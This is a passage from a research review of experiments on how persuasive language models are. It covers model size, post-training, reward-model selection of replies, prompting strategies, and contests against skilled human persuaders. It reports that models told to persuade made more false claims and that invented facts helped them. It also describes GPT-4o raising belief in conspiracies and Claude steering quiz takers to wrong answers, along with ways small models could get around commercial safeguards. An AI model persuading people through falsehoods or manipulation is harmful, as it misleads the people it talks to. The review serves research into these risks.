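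The curve rises by about 10.5 points between 70 million parameters, the size of the smallest model, and an assumed 300 billion. Most of that rise comes among the smaller models. Readers were unusually likely to attribute messages from the smallest, Pythia-70M, to an AI, and the analysis suggests that models whose messages were often incoherent or off topic did not persuade people at all. The researchers estimate a ceiling of about 12 points for models without special training in persuasion. The gain from a tenfold increase in size varied by issue, from about 0.9 to 4.9 points for issues within one standard deviation of the average.

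Neither GPT-4 Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, but the comparison is not very precise. Under the study's assignment probabilities, only about 350 people would have read messages from Qwen1.5-7B, compared with about 2,400 for Claude 3 Opus. If ratings were as spread out as in the earlier railway example, the margin of error on the difference would be at least 3 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage of 2 or 3 points for the larger model. The curve is stronger evidence because it draws on all 24 models. It held up when the researchers left out Pythia-70M, adjusted for differences between families and tried other assumptions about the sizes of the commercial models.

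### Law or diminishing returns?

The study's 2024 preprint was titled *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*. The published title refers only to diminishing returns. The two are compatible, since a logarithmic curve is one form of diminishing returns, but the second is a weaker claim and easier to defend. Calling the curve a law suggests that it can be extended to larger models, and the data leave considerable doubt about that.

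The researchers also fitted four other curves. The table compares them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises complicated curves, and by their average error in predicting a model left out of the fitting. Lower values are better on both measures.

| Curve | What happens at very large sizes | AIC above the best | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | Levels off | 0 | 1.40 |
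| Logistic | Levels off | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Logarithmic | Keeps rising | 9.4 | 1.47 |
| Power law | Keeps rising | 11.3 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | Levels off | 95.4 | 3.17 |

The curve with the best AIC levels off, and a gap of 9.4 is substantial by common rules of thumb. But the top four curves have similar prediction errors, and the logarithmic curve comes second on BIC, a similar criterion that penalises complexity more heavily, only 1.5 behind the log-logistic. The experiment is good evidence that returns diminish but much weaker evidence about whether they stop. For a model ten times larger than the assumed 300 billion parameters, the logarithmic curve implies a gain of 2.9 points and the log-logistic curve less than 1.

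The evidence is also thinnest for the largest models. Only four of the 24 models had more than 40 billion parameters, and two of those were the commercial models, whose sizes are unknown and whose post-training was different. Unconfirmed reports put those two at about 1.7 trillion parameters. If the reports are right, the curve is flatter and the case that persuasiveness levels off with size is stronger, because the same effects came from much larger models. But if developers made these two models less persuasive in post-training, the study would underestimate how much size helps. Hackenburg and colleagues think this unlikely, because both models readily wrote political messages on request, and because training a model to argue badly would probably damage its other writing.

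Even if persuasiveness levelled off completely, expected harm could still grow. A 7-billion-parameter model with modest public post-training appears to write messages about as persuasive as those of the best models of 2024, so many more people can afford to run a persuasive model. In the simple model of expected harm, this increases the number of opportunities for manipulation, even if the chance of success stays the same.

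### Why larger models did better

The researchers looked for features of the messages that might explain the advantage of larger models. Length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral and emotional language did not significantly predict how persuasive a model was. The only significant predictor was what they call task completion.

A message could score three points for task completion, one each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the correct side. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 581 of 600 judgements. GPT-4, which matched the human scores 96% of the time, then scored the full set. Models that averaged 2 or less had an estimated persuasive effect of zero, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Once the analysis adjusted for task completion, the relationship between model size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was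 no longer statistically significant.

Larger models may have persuaded more people simply because they more reliably wrote a sensible message on the right subject. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores for this, so even larger models could not become more persuasive by improving on it.

The explanation is plausible but far from proven. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance and could not randomly assign task completion to models. Size and task completion also rise together, so their effects are hard to separate with only 24 models. A non-significant result does not show that size has no remaining effect. Because the score stops at 3, it cannot distinguish a competent essay from a brilliant one, and it could easily miss what makes the best persuaders better than coherent ones.

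### A limit on people or a limit on 200 words

The levelling off could mean that people will not move much further on these issues whatever anyone tells them, or that 200 words from an unknown author are not enough to move them further. In later experiments by Hackenburg's group, conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A conversation would do no better than a short message if the limit lay entirely in people, so at least part of the limit seems to come from the format.

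Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor interacting with them was clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. The result doesn't rule out a modest advantage, and the two groups used different designs, but it is a reason not to assume that tailoring or interaction always helps.

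Models may be able to write more persuasive messages even within 200 words. In the 24-model study, the effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, after allowing for chance and for differences between issues and models. Being one standard deviation above the average therefore added more to a message's effect than a tenfold increase in model size. Some of this variation probably reflects small models failing at the task. But if capable models' messages vary too, a system that could identify its best message before sending it would be more persuasive without being any larger.

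Newer models also differ in persuasiveness, which would be surprising if they had all reached a common ceiling. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, and the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. The developers' post-training also differs, so this ranking cannot show how much of the gap is due to size.

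### Anthropic's comparison of Claude generations

A month before the 24-model experiment finished, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), which reached a different conclusion about scaling. The study compared five models from three generations of Claude: two "compact" models, which are smaller and cheaper, and three larger "frontier" models.

The study covered 28 topics on which few people have fixed opinions, such as rules for emotional AI companions, with one claim on each side. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words for it, and rated their support again. Three people read each argument, and 3,832 people took part. The human-written arguments came from ordinary participants, who competed for a bonus.

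In both classes, each new generation was more persuasive than the last. Claude 3 Opus scored highest of the five models, and its score was not significantly different from that of the human writers. Anthropic concluded that models become more persuasive as they get "larger and more capable".

This comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of capability, because successive generations of Claude differ in training data and post-training as well as size. Anthropic's results are compatible with a logarithmic curve, since a new generation may be much larger than the last, but they are equally compatible with improvements unrelated to size. Five models are also too few to show whether gains are slowing. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on AI in legal decisions, cites Anthropic's study as evidence that size is an important predictor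 of persuasion, but the study is better evidence that newer Claude models were more persuasive than older ones.

The control condition was also weak. Participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their opinions barely changed. This shows that they were not answering at random, but people who would never pretend to doubt such facts might still raise a rating on AI companions to be polite.

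The researchers gave each model four prompts, one of which allowed it to invent facts, statistics and sources. This deceptive prompt was the most persuasive overall. The study's main result averages the four prompts into one score, so it doesn't show how much of a model's success came from making things up.

### Tests with an AI listener

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a second language model as the listener. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its test on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about influencing a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal.

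For example, suppose 30% of a company's products are good, and a customer will buy only if the chance that a product is good is at least 50%. With no information the customer never buys, and with full information they buy 30% of the time. But the company could commit to a test that passes every good product and three-sevenths of the bad ones. Then 60% of products pass, half of those are good, and the customer buys every product that passes. The company sells twice as much as it would with full information, even though it never lies and the customer knows exactly how the test works.

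In the experiment, a persuader argued for a claim, and the listener, Llama-3.1-8B, chose one of seven positions from strong opposition to strong support. The table shows the average movement on that scale across 475 cases.

| Persuader | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
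| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

Cheng and You conclude that persuasive ability improves with model size. The strongest models did much better, but they also came from different developers and were trained differently. The two Llama models in the table offer the closest comparison of size alone, and almost nine times as many parameters added only 0.02 points. Training a model to persuade the same listener had a larger effect. It raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's gain over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38, close to that of the 70-billion-parameter model without this training.

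Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, compared four sizes of Qwen1.5, from 1.8 billion to 14 billion parameters. Two models played invented characters. One argued about propaganda statements, and the other answered five questions about its beliefs before and after hearing the argument. Larger persuaders were only marginally more persuasive, and sometimes slightly less. The listener's size made more difference, with the 7-billion-parameter listener changing its answers most and the 14-billion-parameter one hardly changing them at all.

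Roy's measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, captures how much the pattern of answers changed but not in which direction, so an argument that backfired and hardened the listener's opposition would count as persuasive. Qwen1.5-7B came last of nine persuaders in Roy's full ranking, although a version of the same model with different post-training had persuaded human readers about as well as Claude 3 Opus. The two studies compared it with different models, but a developer who relied on the AI test might well have dismissed Qwen1.5-7B as a weak persuader.

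A larger and more recent experiment also found no reliable advantage for size. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, had pairs of models classify texts, for example as sarcastic or literal. When the two disagreed, one (the listener) was shown the answer and explanation of the other (the speaker) and then reconsidered. The apparent advantage of larger models came mostly from swaying copies of themselves, and it disappeared when different models were paired. Influence scores, which run from 0 to 1, varied more between listeners (a standard deviation of 0.19) than between speakers (0.10). The speakers had written their explanations before any disagreement, so the experiment measures influence more than deliberate attempts to persuade.

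These tests are weak evidence about people because the results depend heavily on the model being persuaded. In Cheng and You's experiment, a single round with DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23 points and Mistral-7B by 1.48, and no one knows whether either model responds as a person would. Cheng and You also asked 45 people to review transcripts, and their ratings suggested that the model being persuaded changed its position in reasonable ways. But those ratings don't show whether the same arguments would change a person's mind. In Anthropic's 2024 study, persuasiveness scores generated by models correlated poorly with human judgements.

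Models also respond to different things than people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used an online forum where people post an opinion and confirm when a reply has changed it. People and models agreed on the strongest signs of a persuasive reply, but people were more swayed by new content and assertive language, while models favoured formatting and closeness to the original topic. Models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. An AI listener could therefore underrate a persuader that uses guilt or fear, which are among the most relevant manipulative cues here.

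## Model size, training and instructions in live conversations

Much of the evidence on live conversations comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. Talking with a model persuaded people more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, by 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5.

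A conversation also contains more argument than a short message. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average, whereas a 200-word message takes about a minute to read. In similar experiments by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots typically wrote 614 words per conversation in one study and 757 in the other. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the amount of material rather than the back-and-forth. An essay as long as the conversation would be a fairer comparison.

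The advantage of conversation over a written message had also nearly disappeared a month later, when Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from their first experiment for their opinions again. The effect of talking to GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the effect of reading its message from 6.1 to 3.0. The later estimates have margins of error of 1 to 1.5 points, so a modest lasting difference is still possible. The fading matters less to a fraudster, who needs the victim to believe a story only until the payment goes through, than to a propagandist, who needs the belief to last until election day.

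### Returns to scale

In the three experiments, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues. To study scale, the researchers used 17 models with no special training in persuasion. They gave most of the open-weight models the same post-training on 100,000 general conversations, and used the other models as their developers had released them.

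| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in pretraining computation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Uniformly trained by the researchers | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own releases | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The figure for developers' releases is hard to interpret. Its interval includes zero but also just includes 1.83, so it does not show that scale stops mattering in commercial models. The estimate comes from only a few models, and the sizes of the largest are guesses. For GPT-4.5, the researchers relied on industry insiders' remarks that it took about ten times as much computation as GPT-4. Most importantly, differences in the developers' undisclosed post-training could hide the benefit of size, as in the single-message study.

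Results for individual models show how much post-training can matter. The top five rows below come from the first experiment and the other four from the third.

| Model | Who did the post-training | Computation (10²¹ operations) | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | Researchers | 7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Researchers | 168 | 5.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | Researchers | 1,296 | 6.3 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-chat | Alibaba | 1,296 | 8.7 |
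| Llama3-405B | Researchers | 36,450 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | OpenAI | about 38,100 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | OpenAI | about 38,100 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | about 210,000 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | about 464,000 | 9.1 |

The two versions of Qwen1.5-72B have the same pretraining, but Alibaba's version was 2.4 points more persuasive than the researchers'. On the curve for uniformly trained models, a gain that large would take about 20 times as much computation. The single-message study's pilot had found no significant difference between four post-trained versions of one model. Post-training may matter more in a conversation because it can affect things such as how a model answers an objection. The pilot was also much smaller, so it could have missed a difference.

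The difference between the two releases of GPT-4o was larger still. Across all the conditions in the third experiment, the March 2025 release was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one. A hundredfold increase in computation would add slightly less, 3.19 points, according to the curve for all 17 models. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference between the releases to post-training, which is the most likely explanation, although they had to assume the two were the same size. If they are right, a routine update can make a chatbot a third more persuasive without making it larger, and a safety team that checks only for larger models would miss the change.

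The gains from scale also seem to shrink among the uniformly trained models. The effect grew by about 3.1 points per tenfold increase in computation from Qwen1.5-0.5B to Qwen1.5-7B, and by about 1.4 points from Qwen1.5-7B to Llama3-405B. A flexible curve predicted these models' results somewhat better than a straight line on the logarithmic scale, but the improvement was not statistically significant, so the researchers kept the line.

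### Training a model to persuade

None of the models in that comparison had been trained specifically to persuade. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training models to do this. The simpler was fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples. They selected 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment and trained the model to produce similar replies.

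The other method used a reward model. The researchers took 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the participant's opinion had moved, and trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict that movement from the conversation so far. Then, at each turn of a new conversation:

1. The persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies.
2. The reward model scored each one by how persuasive it was likely to be.
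3. The participant saw only the reply with the highest score.

This procedure leaves the persuading model's parameters unchanged. The model generates responses as it otherwise would, and the reward model selects the best of them.

The researchers tested each method alone, both together and neither, on Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The reward model added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant, and combining the two brought no extra benefit. Fine-tuning may have failed because a conversation can succeed when the participant is easy to persuade, and a model that imitates such conversations may learn little about how to persuade anyone else. The reward model learns from the same noisy data, but it compares different replies to the same person at the same moment.

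Hackenburg and colleagues reported in the study's preprint that the reward model raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, a far larger model. The researchers conclude that people with modest computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. A model of this size can run on a laptop. But the reward model that chose its replies was a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Anyone wanting to avoid commercial safeguards completely would need their own reward model, and the experiment does not show how well a small one would work.

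Commercial models gained much less from the reward model. It made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third, where it chose from 20 candidate answers. The average gain was 0.63 points, on top of an effect of 9.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models give more consistent answers, so the reward model has less to choose between.

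A reward model gains less by choosing among candidate replies when they are similarly persuasive. Suppose the candidates' persuasiveness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of *s*, and the reward model always picks the best one. On average, the best of 12 candidates is 1.63 × *s* above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 × *s* above it. Halving *s* therefore halves the gain, while going from 12 candidates to 20 raises it by only 15%. A developer could get more variety by drawing candidates from several prompts. In the experiments, all the candidates for a reply came from the same prompt, so the researchers regard their results as a lower bound on what a reward model can achieve.

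### Personal details and instructions

Personal information made surprisingly little difference to how persuasive the models were, although many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting what it knows about each individual. The researchers tried giving models a participant's initial rating and written reasons, fine-tuning on conversations that included personal data, and supplying the reward model with details such as age, gender, education and party. Averaged over these methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than a point.

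The comparison measures the value of knowing details about a person in advance. Even without a profile, a chatbot can respond to whatever the person types, so the "non-personalised" conversations were already tailored to some extent. The details were also fairly ordinary, such as age and voting habits, which may be of little use in an argument about rail fares. The experiment did not test how persuasive a companion app could be after a year of private conversations.

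Instructions had a larger effect. In each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. The basic one told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it to:

- provide facts and evidence
- tell stories
- show that similar people agree
- appeal to the person's own moral values (moral reframing)
- draw out the person's views before arguing (deep canvassing)
- use techniques from parliamentary debates
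- choose freely among all these strategies.

The prompt telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which researchers had developed for persuasion between people, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. This doesn't show that they are poor techniques, because deep canvassing, for example, depends on the person feeling listened to, and people may not feel that with a chatbot.

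### How much of the effect comes from facts?

To find out why the factual prompt worked, the researchers measured claim density, the number of checkable claims a model made per conversation. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from about 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Prompts that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. Differences in claim density accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, and 75% among the developers' own releases.

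However, the researchers randomly assigned prompts, not numbers of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model sound more confident, organise its answers better or ask fewer questions. The reward model increased the uniformly trained models' output by only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim would explain about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added. Claim density seems to matter, but the reward model must have selected mostly for something else.

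Newer models also respond differently to the same instruction. Chen and colleagues compared the plain and factual prompts on four models in November 2025, using two US issues. The table shows how many percentage points each chatbot added to the share of people on its side. This measure differs from the average shifts that Hackenburg and colleagues reported.

| Model | Plain prompt | Factual prompt |
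|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Most of these differences are small compared with their margins of error. The drop for GPT-5 is more convincing, partly because GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop, from 17.1 to 12.7, in a larger experiment that August. Asking for facts made OpenAI's recent models less persuasive, although it had helped the OpenAI models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. The choice of prompt therefore matters when testing how persuasive a model can be. GPT-5 appears to be the weakest of the four with the factual prompt, but it is narrowly the strongest with the plain one.

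Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for the use of ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no clear association with how far people were persuaded. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition or phoning a representative, had the strongest association. Such suggestions may help persuade people, or chatbots may make them to people who are already persuaded. The researchers caution against treating these associations as causal.

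### Voters in three countries

A study of real elections again suggests that facts matter in AI persuasion. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* on the same day as the *Science* paper, Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the main candidates in an upcoming national election. They randomly assigned each of the 2,306 participants in the US experiment to a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Later experiments covered Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki in Poland. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a Nature Asia press release on the study.

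In the US study that Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to be respectful, stick to facts and adapt its arguments to their stated preferences. Support for the candidate the chatbot favored rose by around 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Discussing policies was more persuasive than discussing personalities, and opponents of a candidate shifted their views more than supporters did.

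*AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, voters who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points. An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced effects of more than 10 points. One plausible reason is that by autumn 2024 Americans had already heard most of what there was to hear about Trump, whereas few had settled views on psychedelics.

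Lin and colleagues also examined 27 strategies that their chatbots used, and giving facts was among the best predictors of success. In a separate test, telling the chatbot not to use facts and evidence made it less persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban could make a model perform worse in general. A person forbidden to mention facts would probably argue badly too, and that would tell us little about whether a speaker who already uses some facts would be more persuasive with more of them.

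### Accuracy

The chatbots in the *Nature* experiments had instructions to be truthful but still made some false claims. In all three countries, chatbots supporting the more right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai see this as a sign that political persuasion by AI can exploit gaps in models' knowledge.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked accuracy on a larger scale, using a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. It scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores above 50 as accurate. By that standard 81% of all claims were accurate. But several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

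| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the reward model to Llama models | Up 2.3 points | Down 2.2 points |
| Replacing the August 2024 GPT-4o with the March 2025 one | Up 3.5 points | Down 12.5 points |
| Fine-tuning Llama models on persuasive conversations | No significant change | Up 4.9 points |

The prompt for facts and evidence had the same drawback in some of the most persuasive models. With that prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The model also made over 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. Using 25 and 10 as round numbers, that works out to roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims in a typical conversation with the factual prompt and two without it.

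The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive models, prompts and training moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who disagreed at the start. The combination made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or almost seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation in the study contained 5.6 claims, with 16%, or fewer than one, inaccurate.

There are two reasons for some caution about the exact percentages. The human fact-checkers' scores agreed well with the automated ones, but the fact-checkers reviewed only messages from the August 2024 GPT-4o, which was not among the least accurate models. Also, GPT-4.5's accuracy with the factual prompt was 56% in the second experiment and 72% in the third, even though both experiments drew on the same set of issues, so a gap of a few points between two models may mean little.

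The falsehoods may have made the models more persuasive, or they may have been a by-product of making more claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that a model asked for ever more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and starts using weaker material. Two results support the by-product explanation. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. And when they told a 405-billion-parameter Llama model to use made-up information, it was slightly less persuasive than with the ordinary factual prompt, though the difference was not significant.

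The test with made-up information was weak because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to reveal much about how persuasive lying is. By contrast, the prompt that allowed invented facts was the most persuasive overall in Anthropic's 2024 study of written arguments. The evidence therefore does not support the claim in the subheading of Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that AIs are "equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying".

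### Lowering and raising belief in conspiracies

A persuader can find true facts for either side of most policy questions. Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because an honest persuader has far more to say against a false theory than for it.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested honest persuasion in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that specific evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with it. Belief fell by about 20% on average (for example, from 80 to 64 out of 100), and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true, one misleading and none false.

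In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) then tested whether a model could both raise and lower belief in conspiracy theories. Each of the 2,724 participants discussed a theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version produced similar results. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase.

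When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became much less able to raise belief in conspiracies, so falsehoods seem to have contributed to its persuasiveness. This is compatible with the results on UK policy issues, where a model can often replace a false claim with a true one. But the truth would defeat the purpose of a chatbot that defends a conspiracy theory or works for a fraudster. An average over hundreds of political issues could therefore understate how much deception adds to persuasion in the cases where it does the most damage.

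### Is inaccurate persuasion manipulation?

AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) attributes the models' success to the number of claims they make rather than to mastery of psychological manipulation. This distinction is too sharp, because misrepresenting the facts can also be manipulation, and in some conditions more than a third of the claims were inaccurate.

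Philosophers who think manipulation has to be intentional would not count a false claim as manipulation on that basis alone. A model might give the wrong figure for hospital waiting times because it learned a wrong figure, because it guessed, or because training had favoured whatever figure sounded most convincing. A fact-checker would mark the figure wrong in all three cases, but only the last resembles manipulation, and even then nobody need have wanted the model to deceive. The reward model in these experiments, for instance, scored replies only on how persuasive they were likely to be, so a false claim lowered the score only if it made the reply less persuasive.

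El-Sayed and colleagues' definition depends on whether the errors are likely to impair someone's decision, regardless of intent. One minor error among 20 sound claims probably would not, but seven inaccurate claims in a nine-minute conversation might well, because few people can check that many as they go. On this view, the number of claims the model makes is part of the problem, even if each would be easy to check alone.

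David Rand, a senior author on both the *Science* and *Nature* studies, told AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". For example, a chatbot could argue for a new drug by citing three successful trials and leaving out the nine that failed, and a fact-checker who checked each claim separately would find them all accurate.

Testers could learn more by asking a model the same factual question twice, once neutrally and once while it is trying to persuade someone. If it gives the wrong figure both times, it is probably just mistaken. If it gives the right figure when asked neutrally and a more convenient one when persuading, the error depends on the goal, which is much closer to deception.

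These experiments are weak evidence of how often a model would manipulate on its own, because the researchers told every model to persuade. But between the two releases of GPT-4o, persuasiveness and inaccuracy rose together under the same instructions. If inaccurate claims of this kind count as manipulation, the newer model manipulated more often as well as persuading better, which is worse than if its propensity had stayed the same. If they are unintended errors, its propensity may not have changed, but the newer model would still leave more people believing false claims.

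## Contests between AI and skilled human persuaders

A persuasive effect of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing how well a person would have done in the same conversation. Comparing AI with skilled human persuaders also tests the suggestion that persuasion has a ceiling not far above what skilled people already achieve.

Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. Because the studies used different scales, they converted the results to Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The overall result was 0.02 in AI's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings were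 as spread out as in the earlier railway example, AI's lead would be about half a point out of 100, and the upper end of the interval would be 2.6 points.

These results average near zero, but 76% of the variation between them is more than chance would explain. The type of model, the format and the topic together seemed to account for most of the variation, but Hölbling and colleagues had only 12 comparisons and warn that the good fit may be an accident. Their analysis also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, other things being equal, which is hard to believe. Every comparison with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used a single written message and every comparison with Claude used a conversation, so only the four GPT-4 comparisons could help to separate the effect of the model from that of the format.

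The average reflects an older generation of systems, because the search for studies ended in May 2025 and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

### Persuaders with money at stake

One of the seven studies was the quiz experiment that prompted Jack Clark to announce the arrival of superpersuasion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) asked 888 people ten two-choice questions. Some took the quiz alone. The rest chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human persuaders, without knowing which. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders for successful persuasion.

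When Claude argued for an answer, people chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human persuader did. The table shows how this affected their scores.

| What the persuader argued for | Correct answers with no persuader | With a human persuader | With Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| The wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people made about 15 more mistakes per 100 questions than people who answered alone, roughly twice the increase that human persuaders caused. Few experiments come this close to measuring how often attempted deception succeeds, because the persuaders on these questions were trying to create a false belief, and the control group shows how often people would have been wrong anyway.

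Claude's lead over human persuaders was larger when it argued for the wrong answer (10.3 points) than for the right one (3.5 points). This does not show a special talent for deception, because people answering alone already got 70% of the answers right, which left an honest persuader at most 30 answers in 100 to correct and a dishonest one up to 70 to make wrong.

In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than human persuaders overall, though it was better at misleading people. This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to a person or to DeepSeek.

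Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points over human persuaders and fell by about 1 point per question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mostly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but the result fits Levy and colleagues' suggestion that a failed attempt puts people on guard.

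To find out why Claude did better, Liu and colleagues compared how the persuaders wrote. Claude used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", and persuaders who used more of these words tended to succeed more often. But DeepSeek used them even more than Claude and was less persuasive, so certainty can't fully explain Claude's advantage. A simpler difference is that Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote 14.

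### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against more skilled persuaders than people who type 14 words to a stranger for a small bonus. Its four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The first three covered ten UK policy issues, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

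On the AI side were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with instructions to persuade mainly by giving information. On the human side were four groups:

- **Random laypeople** came from an online panel and had no preparation.
- **Selected laypeople** were roughly the top 10% of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament.
- **Professional canvassers** came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.
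- **Elite debaters** had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions.

The debaters also chose the ten issues by voting for the positions they expected to argue best. In each skilled group, the four most persuasive people won prizes from £250 to £1,000. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus averaging about £8 per conversation, which depended on how their results compared with the AI's.

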